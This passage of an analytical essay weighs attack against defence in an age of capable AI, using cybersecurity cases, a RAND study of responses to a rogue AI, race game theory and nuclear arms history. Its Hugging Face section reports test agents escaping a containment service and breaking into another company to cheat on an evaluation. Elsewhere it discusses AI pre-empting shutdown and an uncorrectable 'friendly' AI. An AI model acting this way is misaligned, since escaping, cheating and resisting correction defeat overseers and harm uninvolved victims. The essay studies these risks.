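| 80 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

AI that makes flaws easier to find lets both sides find more of them. This favors the attacker until the defender has found half the flaws, and favors the defender after that. The shift may come sooner if both sides use similar tools, because they will then tend to find the same flaws.

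The last column shows the effect of a large advantage in resources. It cuts the number of zero-days by nine-tenths, but an attacker may need only one, so the advantage is not enough unless the defender finds nearly every flaw. When the defender has found 50 flaws, the weaker attacker has found five, and there is only about a 3% chance that the defender already knows all five. Even when the defender has found 90, the attacker has at least one zero-day about 63% of the time.

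The shift towards defence also requires that defenders can cover every point of attack if they spend enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is true of missile defence, because interceptors sometimes miss and get in each other's way. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, on average two out of ten missiles get past ten interceptors, and 20 out of 100 get past 100, so more missiles hit when both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

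### Byrnes's argument

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes (2022) doubts that good AI would save the world from bad AI. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, he argues that defenders could have powerful, well-behaved systems and still lose. Some attacks take far fewer resources than the defence against them. Responsible people have to obey laws and keep the public's trust, and they may hesitate to give their own AI the power it would need. An out-of-control AI has none of these constraints and needs to succeed only once.

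Optimists reply that defenders have far more money and compute, get the best systems first, and can prepare during the months before rogue groups catch up. The essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* accepts that defenders have many weak points to protect, but suggests that aligned AI might contribute enough to defence to make pauses and other difficult agreements less necessary. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* points out that if defence is easier than attack, building defences makes at least as much sense as striking first, which would remove much of the reason for a pivotal act.

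Computer security is the best place to test these claims, because both attackers and defenders already use capable AI.

### Finding flaws, fixing them and being attacked

In early 2026, Firefox's developers used one of Anthropic's models to find 22 security flaws in the browser. They then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic calls the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Mythos found 271 more flaws, all fixed in Firefox 150. Willison (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

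Mozilla had the model before attackers did, because Anthropic first gave it only to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) says these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But their head start lasted only about four months, until Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August. That model can also build complete attacks by itself, and in simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its models have found over 2,400 flaws. The article also mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government by open-source AI agents.

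Software maintainers may struggle to keep up with so many discoveries. Mozilla's large professional security team fixed 271 flaws in one release, but much of the world's software depends on a few volunteers. Fixing 10,000 flaws in the four months before GLM-5.3 appeared would have required maintainers to fix 2,500 a month.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, somebody has to write a fix, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most attacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched. Companies often delay because they must first test whether a fix might crash their systems, or because installing it means shutting something down.

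A published fix can even help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this for Epoch AI in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users, and up to 48 hours to turn them into an attack. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have stolen a file from anyone who opened the attacker's web page, even if they didn't click on anything.

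The $1,000 excludes preparation and earlier experiments, which brought the total to over $100,000. But if the method kept working, an attacker who had already paid for the preparation could attack every weekly release of Firefox, which has around 200 million users, for about $52,000 a year.

The experiment is good evidence that attackers can now exploit the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. It is weaker evidence about the overall balance between attack and defense, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about that. GLM-5.3 failed against Google Chrome after they spent about another $100,000. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed in the next release.

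Defenders can shorten the delay or keep fixes secret until they are ready to deliver them. Secrecy will not help for long, because AI can also work out what a fix changed by examining the finished program. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build attacks from 8 of 21 Windows fixes without seeing the source code. Criminals are also getting faster. Digital Today, citing a Google report, describes two flaws that attackers used soon after disclosure, one within 10 hours and the other within 20.

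Defenders could also let AI install the repairs. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a future in which organisations use AI to find and patch flaws in other companies' software without waiting for the vendor. This might remove most of the delay, but a hospital would have to let an AI rewrite the programs that run its equipment. Byrnes expects organisations to be reluctant to allow this kind of thing, and their reluctance is reasonable. Better AI will find and fix flaws faster, but defenders won't get the full benefit until they trust it to act without human approval.

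### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case with capable AI on both sides. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to cheat.

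OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced the activity to the test but decided not to end it. On July 5 they discovered that agents had taken over an internal service meant to keep them off the internet. They shut it down, made repairs and resumed testing two days later. By July 8 agents had found another way out, and between July 11 and 13 they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that they gained administrator control of several groups of servers there in under 13 hours.

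Hugging Face uses language models to sort real threats from routine security alerts, and this system detected the attack. Staff shut the agents out, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They then used AI to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this took hours instead of the usual days. The company found that the agents had reached some internal data, but saw no sign that they had tampered with its public models. It published its account on July 16, and OpenAI realized on July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

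Several news reports give a Chinese model a larger part in the defence than Hugging Face does. Fortune (2026) says the company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to detect the attack, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) says it used the model to detect and respond to it. Shen (2026) credits the model with containing the attack in the headline *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*. Hugging Face's own account mentions using GLM-5.2 only to analyse the log, and does not say which model detected the attack. OpenAI wrote that Hugging Face had begun containment and analysis with open-source models, which may explain some of the confusion. Defenders therefore did rely on a Chinese open model to investigate the attack, but there is no good evidence that the model detected or stopped it.

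The guardrails on the commercial models that refused to help with the analysis could not distinguish somebody investigating an attack from somebody carrying one out. This supports Byrnes's point that defenders follow rules that attackers ignore. But the handicap was partly avoidable. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access to its models for security work, and Hugging Face advises other companies to have a model ready on their own machines.

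GLM-5.2 was also much weaker than the attackers. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found it about as good at hacking as an American model released in February. A defender's AI need not always match the attacker's, because reading a log is easier than breaking into a company, and the defender knows its own systems. That is encouraging for small companies that cannot get the best models. However, the analysis only helped Hugging Face understand an attack that had already succeeded and clean up after it.

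People were slower than the software on both sides. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. OpenAI's staff saw warnings and let the test continue. The obvious remedy is to let defensive AI act by itself, but the attackers were also AI agents that had gone beyond what their owners intended. A company could reasonably conclude from the incident both that it needs faster automatic defences and that it should not trust an AI with more power.

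It can reduce this conflict by giving its AI permission in advance for actions that are easy to reverse, such as cutting off a suspicious machine or cancelling a password. An AI fighting a worldwide attack would need much broader powers. It might have to search millions of private computers, or break into machines in countries that had not agreed to it. Governments could authorise some of this in an emergency, but probably not in 13 hours unless they had decided the rules beforehand.

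### Whether one success is enough

The attack on Hugging Face required many successes in a row. The agents had to leave the test environment, reach the internet, find credentials and then take over one machine after another. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the defender has a 20% chance of stopping it at each. The attacker completes all ten only 11% of the time. Defenders can do well with several mediocre barriers, as long as the same trick doesn't defeat all of them.

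An attacker who can keep trying is much harder to stop. With 30 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 97%. Human criminals risk arrest when they fail, but AI agents can make thousands of attempts cheaply. The defender has to learn from each failure or find whoever is running the agents and shut them down. Repeated attempts are riskier for an AI that is trying to stay hidden, because a single detection could expose it.

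The harm from one successful attack also varies. Hugging Face repaired its systems and went back to work, as most victims of hacking do. A society can survive many such attacks, but it could not recover from one that killed everyone or left a hostile superintelligence in permanent control. Byrnes's point is therefore strongest for the attacks that matter most.

### Diseases move faster than vaccines

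Biology is much less favourable to defenders, because they have to make and distribute physical things. A vaccine manufacturer has to make at least one dose for each person, while a software company can copy a fix to 200 million computers for almost nothing. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days later, but Britain did not begin vaccinating the public until December. Better AI could hardly have saved much time on the design. It might have shortened the trials and sped up the factories, but researchers would still have had to wait for volunteers' bodies to respond.

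A disease can spread widely without a factory to produce it. If the number of infections doubled every five days, one case would become about a million in 100 days. Early detection helps a great deal, because an outbreak found 20 days sooner would have one-sixteenth as many infections when it was found. But early detection requires sensors, laboratories and staff in the right places before the outbreak starts, and somebody has to act on the result.

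Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions suggest which biological defences might work. Nobody can prepare a vaccine against every disease an AI might invent, so vaccines alone cannot cover every point of attack. Masks and air filters come closer because they block airborne diseases in general. If a reusable mask costs $30, buying one for each of 340 million Americans would cost about $10 billion. If a group could create and release a disease for $1 million, the defender would have to spend 10,000 times as much as the attacker, but the United States could still afford the masks. Defence can therefore be possible even when it costs far more than attack, if the defender is rich enough, but the government has to buy the masks in advance and people have to wear them.

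Defensive acceleration aims to build this protection early. So far, governments have generally waited for a disaster before spending much on such protection. The months before imitators catch up with the best AI help only if people use them to prepare. A few months may be enough to repair a browser but not to put filters in most buildings.

A superintelligence could also choose where to attack. If defenders had secured every computer but not the air supply, it could spread a disease instead, just as Germany went round the Maginot Line. Success in cybersecurity is therefore good evidence that defenders can stop ordinary hackers, but weak evidence that they can stop an enemy able to attack wherever defences are weakest. Garfinkel and Dafoe also note that new technology can create new forms of conflict with a different balance between offence and defence, and nobody can measure that balance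 for weapons a superintelligence has yet to invent.

### A rogue AI already at large

If prevention failed, governments might face a hostile AI with copies on computers all over the world. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, considers three responses: disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised software against the AI. Vermeer does not find a dependable solution among them.

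The nuclear option would wreck the power grids and communications that people need to survive, and some of the AI's hardware might keep working. Shutting down the internet would require thousands of network operators to act together. A shutdown would slow the AI's spread and cut its copies off from each other, but a copy in a data centre with its own power could keep running. It would also disrupt hospitals, banks, food suppliers and the people trying to organise a response.

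Vermeer divides the specialised software into two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread through computer networks and compete with the rogue AI for computing power. A "hunter-killer" AI would search for the rogue system and destroy it. Either could do more selective damage than a nuclear explosion. But both would have to spread widely and act without waiting for human approval, and their makers might lose control of them too.

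A hunter would also have to work faster than its target could multiply. Suppose the rogue AI's surviving copies double every day. If the hunter destroyed 40% of the copies each day, their number would still grow by 20% a day. If it destroyed 90% each day, it could eliminate 10,000 copies in about six days. But the hunter would have to find the copies first, and a few hidden ones could start the process again. If the rogue AI were more intelligent than the hunter, it would also look for ways to deceive the hunter or take control of it.

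A defensive AI would have a better chance against a less capable system built by a small group, particularly if cloud companies switched off infected servers. The attackers might then run out of chips before the defenders did. Supporters of a responsible lead hope for this situation, which depends on finding the system while it is still weak.

Byrnes thinks that ordinary cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to be enough, which leaves drastic measures. Governments could forcibly prevent anyone from building dangerous AI, or build an enormous defensive system after a first disaster, if enough people survived. People could also create a friendly AI that does not let them correct it or switch it off. This AI could act without waiting for hesitant officials, and a hostile government could not order it to stand down. But if its makers had made a mistake in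 its goals, nobody could fix it, and the world would have the uncontrollable superintelligence that the AI was supposed to prevent.

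## Whether racing makes catastrophe more or less likely

Builders who rush are more likely to make a catastrophic mistake, but a builder that slows down may let somebody worse finish first. Most arguments about racing are about which danger is larger.

### The security dilemma

The security dilemma arises because a state's neighbours can see its weapons but not its intentions. If they arm in response, its fears seem confirmed, and everyone spends more without being any safer. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the dilemma is worst when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending, because a state that waits may face a stronger enemy later.

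An AI built to oppose rogue AI could threaten other countries because, unlike a fortress, it could also be used to attack. A system that can find a rogue AI's servers and disable them could probably do the same to another country's power grid. The political scientist Sarah Kreps discusses a further problem in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection. Foreign governments can count missiles, but they can't easily observe the data, code and private computers that progress in AI depends on. Companies also do most of the work, so a company could alarm a foreign government even if its own government didn't intend that.

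Political scientists have long disagreed about whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious international disputes between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71. Critics such as Paul Diehl objected that Wallace had counted the world wars once for each pair of countries, and Diehl's own analysis found little connection. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites a 2005 study by Douglas Gibler and colleagues, who looked only at established rivals and found that arms races did make disputes and wars between them more likely.

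Even a strong correlation would not prove that the weapons caused the wars, because governments also arm when they expect to fight. The largest arms race in history, between the United States and the Soviet Union, never led to a direct war between them, although it came close over Cuba. The historical record is reason to worry about an AI race, but not to expect war. It also contains no evidence about weapons that might turn on their owners.

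### Racing to the precipice

The standard model of that danger comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

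A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Every team then chooses the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Consider a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

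- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/µ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. That costs it ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when a further cut would lose them as much as it gains. Their safety level s is then µ/(en), or 1 (complete safety) if µ/(en) is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

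If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. It will therefore try to overtake unless s is at most Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being challenged. With enmity at 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 runs a 70% risk of disaster.

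With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams usually raise the danger because each has less chance of winning and so less to lose from being careless. They also shrink the leader's average lead over the runner-up. With n teams that lead is µ/(n + 1), so when µ = 2 it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

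A race is more dangerous when the teams know where they stand, because they can tell when skimping on safety would help them win. A team without that knowledge has to choose one safety level for every situation, and with two teams that level is complete safety. Once the teams can see that they are close, the leader has to take risks to stay ahead.

Adding teams can lower the risk of catastrophe. If teams know only their own capability, enmity is 0.5 and µ is 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams but 0.5% with five. The risk falls because only teams that know they are weak skimp on safety under these conditions, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

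Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and merging them, which would reduce enmity (e) and the number of teams (n). However, their model caps enmity at e = 1, which leaves out malicious actors who would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. It also treats a disaster as no worse than losing to a bitter enemy, which makes racing look more attractive than it would to someone who considers extinction worse than defeat.

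### When a state would rather pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that last assumption. In their model two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. It can still win, because the pause is temporary. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates vary widely. Four other quantities affect the choice:

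- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is C. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, whoever causes it.
- The uncertainty, σ, is about whether and how anyone can build a superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a given lead helps.

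If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ). When σ is 0.1, that factor is about 4.5, so a racing state beats an equally capable pausing one 82% of the time.

Let L be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state does better to pause too when

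C > (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1.

If its rival races, it does better to pause when

C > (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1.

For equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Depending on the gap and the cost, the two states are in one of four "worlds":

| World | What the states do | Equal states | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
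| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

With W = 1, losing safely is worth 0, so C is the gap in value between defeat and catastrophe divided by the gap between victory and defeat. A government that considers extinction no worse than domination by its rival has a C of 0 and will race. One that considers extinction ten times as bad as victory is good, both compared with defeat, will pause whatever its rival does. The thresholds for C are lower if winning matters less or the technology is more uncertain. For equal states, reducing W to 0.7 lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9, while raising σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2.

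Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, summits and the creation of national safety institutes. Most of that evidence is about experts, voters and officials who rank below national leaders. Trump's talk of a hoax, a few months after the paper appeared, suggests that his own estimate, which matters most, is very low.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries. The first to succeed gets a payoff A, and the other gets a smaller payoff B. Both lose c if either speeds up at the expense of safety. If x is a careful country's chance of beating a hasty one, each country prefers to speed up, whatever the other does, when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, this happens when c is below 2.4. This is a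 prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if neither sped up. If c is higher, both can remain careful as long as each trusts the other to do the same.

In a second version, the countries compete over many rounds and earn ordinary profits from AI until the decisive system arrives. With c = 1.4 in the same example, careful development can still be stable if it earns enough more per round than speeding up. The difference must be at least 0.11 if the system has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and at least 1 if the chance is 50%. So if nothing else changes, cooperation becomes harder as superintelligence gets closer, and governments that want an agreement should seek one early.

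### A third player who never pauses

Roussel and colleagues model just two countries and leave larger numbers of players to future work. Abraham and colleagues also model only two. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise treats the United States and China as the main players. But a rogue actor is by definition someone who ignores a pause that others accept.

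Suppose the model also includes a third player that always races and has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Each player's chance of winning is proportional to its weight. With σ = 0.1 and two equal states, a state has a weight of 1 if it pauses and about 4.5 if it races. A reckless company with its own data centres might have the same weight as a racing state, while a small group might have a weight of 0.05.

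| Third player | Its chance of winning if both states pause | Catastrophe if both states pause | Catastrophe if both states race |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as a racing state | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Small group | 2% | 1% | 15% |

Racing against the small group is much more dangerous than pausing, because the states would run a 15% risk of their own to avoid a 1% risk from someone else. But if the third player is strong, racing makes a catastrophe less likely, so each state would prefer to race however much it feared one. This reverses the main result of the two-player model, in which a high enough C always leads to a pause. Racing becomes safer than pausing once the third player would have more than about a 39% chance of beating two pausing states.

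In this example, only a rival about as strong as the states justifies racing, not the terrorists that supporters of racing often mention. The states could also take away the strong rival's chips. If that reduced its weight to 0.05, the risk with both states pausing would fall from 35% to 1%, while racing would only reduce it to 27%. A third player is therefore a better reason to enforce a pause than to race, provided that enforcement works.

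The example has two weaknesses, one that understates the case for racing and one that overstates it. A small group may not remain weak during a long pause, since better methods could make superintelligence cheaper to build. The calculation also assumes that the race ends as soon as somebody wins, but Roussel and colleagues admit that a loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence. If so, a state that wins the race has only gained time, unless it also stops the others.

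### The case against racing

Supporters of a race to superintelligence believe that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if these beliefs are correct, racing is dangerous in three ways.

The leader's rival has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes building superintelligent AI. It would hold back if it did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no need to race against it. It would also hold back if it did not know how close the leader was, but a project of that size is hard to hide. It might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close, and the leader would not have the spare time for safety that supporters of racing promise. Spying does not remove the problem, because the lead disappears if the rival can steal the leader's work, and the rival has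 more reason to attack if it can't.

The next danger is that developers lose control of the AI. A system that could overpower every army and every other AI would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. If its makers did keep control, the few people in charge could overpower their own government as easily as a foreign one, so an American victory might end American democracy.

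This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts both assumptions. It is weaker against someone who wants to stay ahead for ordinary economic and military reasons. Katzke and Futerman say that a general technological lead doesn't require a race to superintelligence. The reply also applies only to governments that understand the danger and want to survive, so it doesn't cover a reckless company or an apocalyptic cult.

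Katzke and Futerman compare the choice between states to a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. The state should therefore hold back if q is above 1/9, which requires very little trust. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, q would have to be above 1/2. Katzke and Futerman therefore want reliable inspections, which would raise q whatever the exact payoffs are.

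Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They then reduce the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner would get a decisive advantage. Rivals could steal the winner's model, and being one generation ahead might not be enough to dominate anyone.

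In the resulting table, a state still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The argument therefore needs their further claim that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. That limit is reasonable for a paper about the United States and China, since neither is certain to race. But a malicious group probably won't hold back just because the United States does, so their argument gives little guidance on how to deal with such a group.

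If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Supporters of racing can answer that better AI also speeds up safety research, perhaps enough to compensate. That may be true of work AI can do by itself, but legislatures and treaty negotiators will not work twice as fast. Safety tests are also of little use if competition makes a developer feel unable to stop when a model fails one.

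The best evidence that competition already reduces caution comes from the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, writing in the same RAND collection as Kreps. Around 2023, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if their competitors did, which is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts.

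Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers differently, into losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. Only the third is new, and it could produce a security dilemma between people and AI. People might want to switch off a powerful AI before it became too strong, and the AI might act first because it expected them to try. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has allowed sales of fairly advanced chips to China. If they are right, an American push to build superintelligence first could lead China to start racing.

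The evidence on whether China is racing toward superintelligence is mixed. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach it, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan doesn't establish that China has a national strategy, though such a strategy might not be public. In any case, American companies are racing each other, and Chinese restraint would not stop them.

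Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state that solves the alignment problem should share its solution. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. But the solution, like any advance in alignment, would help malicious builders as well as reckless ones.

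### The case that speed can stabilise

Kreps takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that the dangerous period comes before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when governments know that it is coming but not how close their rivals are. From 1945 to 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were similarly unsure of each other, and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In this account, the sooner AGI arrives, the less time there is for a fatal misjudgement. Afterwards, governments could use it to work out how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and so avoid misreading each other.

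This argument assumes that rivals can observe each other's progress, for example through published test results and the size of training runs. Competition tends to make companies more secretive, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest. If racing causes secrecy, it shortens the uncertain period but makes it more dangerous.

Kreps also expected AGI to be 15 to 30 years away. Cutting 15 years of suspicion to five would be a large gain, but there is much less to gain if AGI is only two or three years away. The benefits after AGI arrives also depend on its being under control, and most opponents of racing doubt it would be. Kreps does consider errors by the AI, but mainly that it might give bad advice during a crisis, not that it might pursue harmful aims of its own.

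Kreps wants rivals to know more about each other, while in Armstrong and colleagues' model such knowledge raises the risk. Both could be right, because the two arguments concern different dangers. A government is less likely to start a war by mistake if it can see its rival's progress, but a developer has more reason to skip a test if it can see a competitor just behind it. An agreement that let each side check the other's precautions as well as its progress could reduce both risks.

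### What racing does to rogue access

Faster development also changes what AI a rogue group can get, and when. METR's November 2026 update estimated that the length of tasks AI can do doubles about every 3.6 months. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need, and rates each model by the length at which it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, so the figure is a rough guide to other abilities.

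If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every D months and a rogue group is L months behind, the best AI can do tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the group's AI can. Open models have recently lagged by four months, so with a doubling every 3.6 months, the best AI can do tasks 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2, times as long. If development were half as fast, with a doubling every 7.2 months, it could do tasks only about 1.5 times as long. Faster racing therefore gives defenders a wider margin over a group that is four months behind.

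But it also brings forward the date when the group becomes dangerous. Suppose that AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe when it can do tasks 32 times as long as today's best models can, which is five doublings away:

| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| The best AI reaches the danger level | after 18 months | after 36 months |
| The rogue group reaches it | after 22 months | after 40 months |
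| The best AI's margin at that point | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |

Racing widens the margin by nearly half but leaves 18 fewer months to prepare. Which matters more depends on the attack. The margin could be decisive if the defender's AI has to defeat the attacker's in a computer network, but the 18 months probably matter more if people need air filters and masks. Whichever speed developers choose, the defenders' AI reaches the danger level only four months before the group's does.

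All this assumes that the lag stays at four months. If followers mostly copy each generation of models, they might instead stay a fixed number of doublings behind. At half speed the lag would then be eight months, and the margin would still be 2.2 times. The group would reach the danger level after 44 months instead of 22, and racing would have no advantage over going slowly.

Racing could also lengthen the lag, if the leaders became more secretive or used their best models to get further ahead. A lag of eight months at full speed would give defenders a 4.7-fold margin, but the group would still reach the danger level after 26 months. The lag would have to grow from four months to 22 for racing not to bring that date forward. If the group stole the leader's model, there would be no lag, and racing would bring the danger 18 months closer.

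The case for slowing down is weakest if only the leaders do it and the followers can make progress without them. Suppose the leaders halve their speed while the followers keep theirs. The followers catch up after eight months and reach the danger level after 22 months, the same as if nobody had slowed down. By then the leaders' AI can handle tasks only about a quarter as long as those the followers' AI can handle. In practice the followers would probably slow down somewhat, because they learn a great deal from the leaders. A slowdown delays rogue groups only to the extent that they depend on the developers who slow down, or that those developers' governments can slow everyone else down too.

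## What nuclear nonproliferation shows

Governments have tried to slow the spread of nuclear weapons since 1945. Nine states now have them, fewer than many people expected, and no terrorist has ever set one off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors as one of the clearest precedents for controlling advanced AI. But several things kept the number of nuclear states down, and only some of them also worked against terrorists or would work on AI.

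### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The offer grew out of a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose advisers included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the committee thought inspections would not be enough, so it wanted a United Nations authority to own all the world's bomb material, from the mine onwards, and to run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

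Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties, which the committee had left out to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union. He insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history. The plan also began with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the Americans would keep their bombs until a later stage. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their uranium and the secrecy of their research, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Moscow proposed instead that all countries destroy their bombs within three months and that the veto remain. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have had to disarm first and rely on other countries not to cheat.

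In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the plan.

Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes, and many American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years. It ended in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe also describe a dilemma that no wording of the plan could have removed, because inspections thorough enough to reassure American leaders would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their state's survival.

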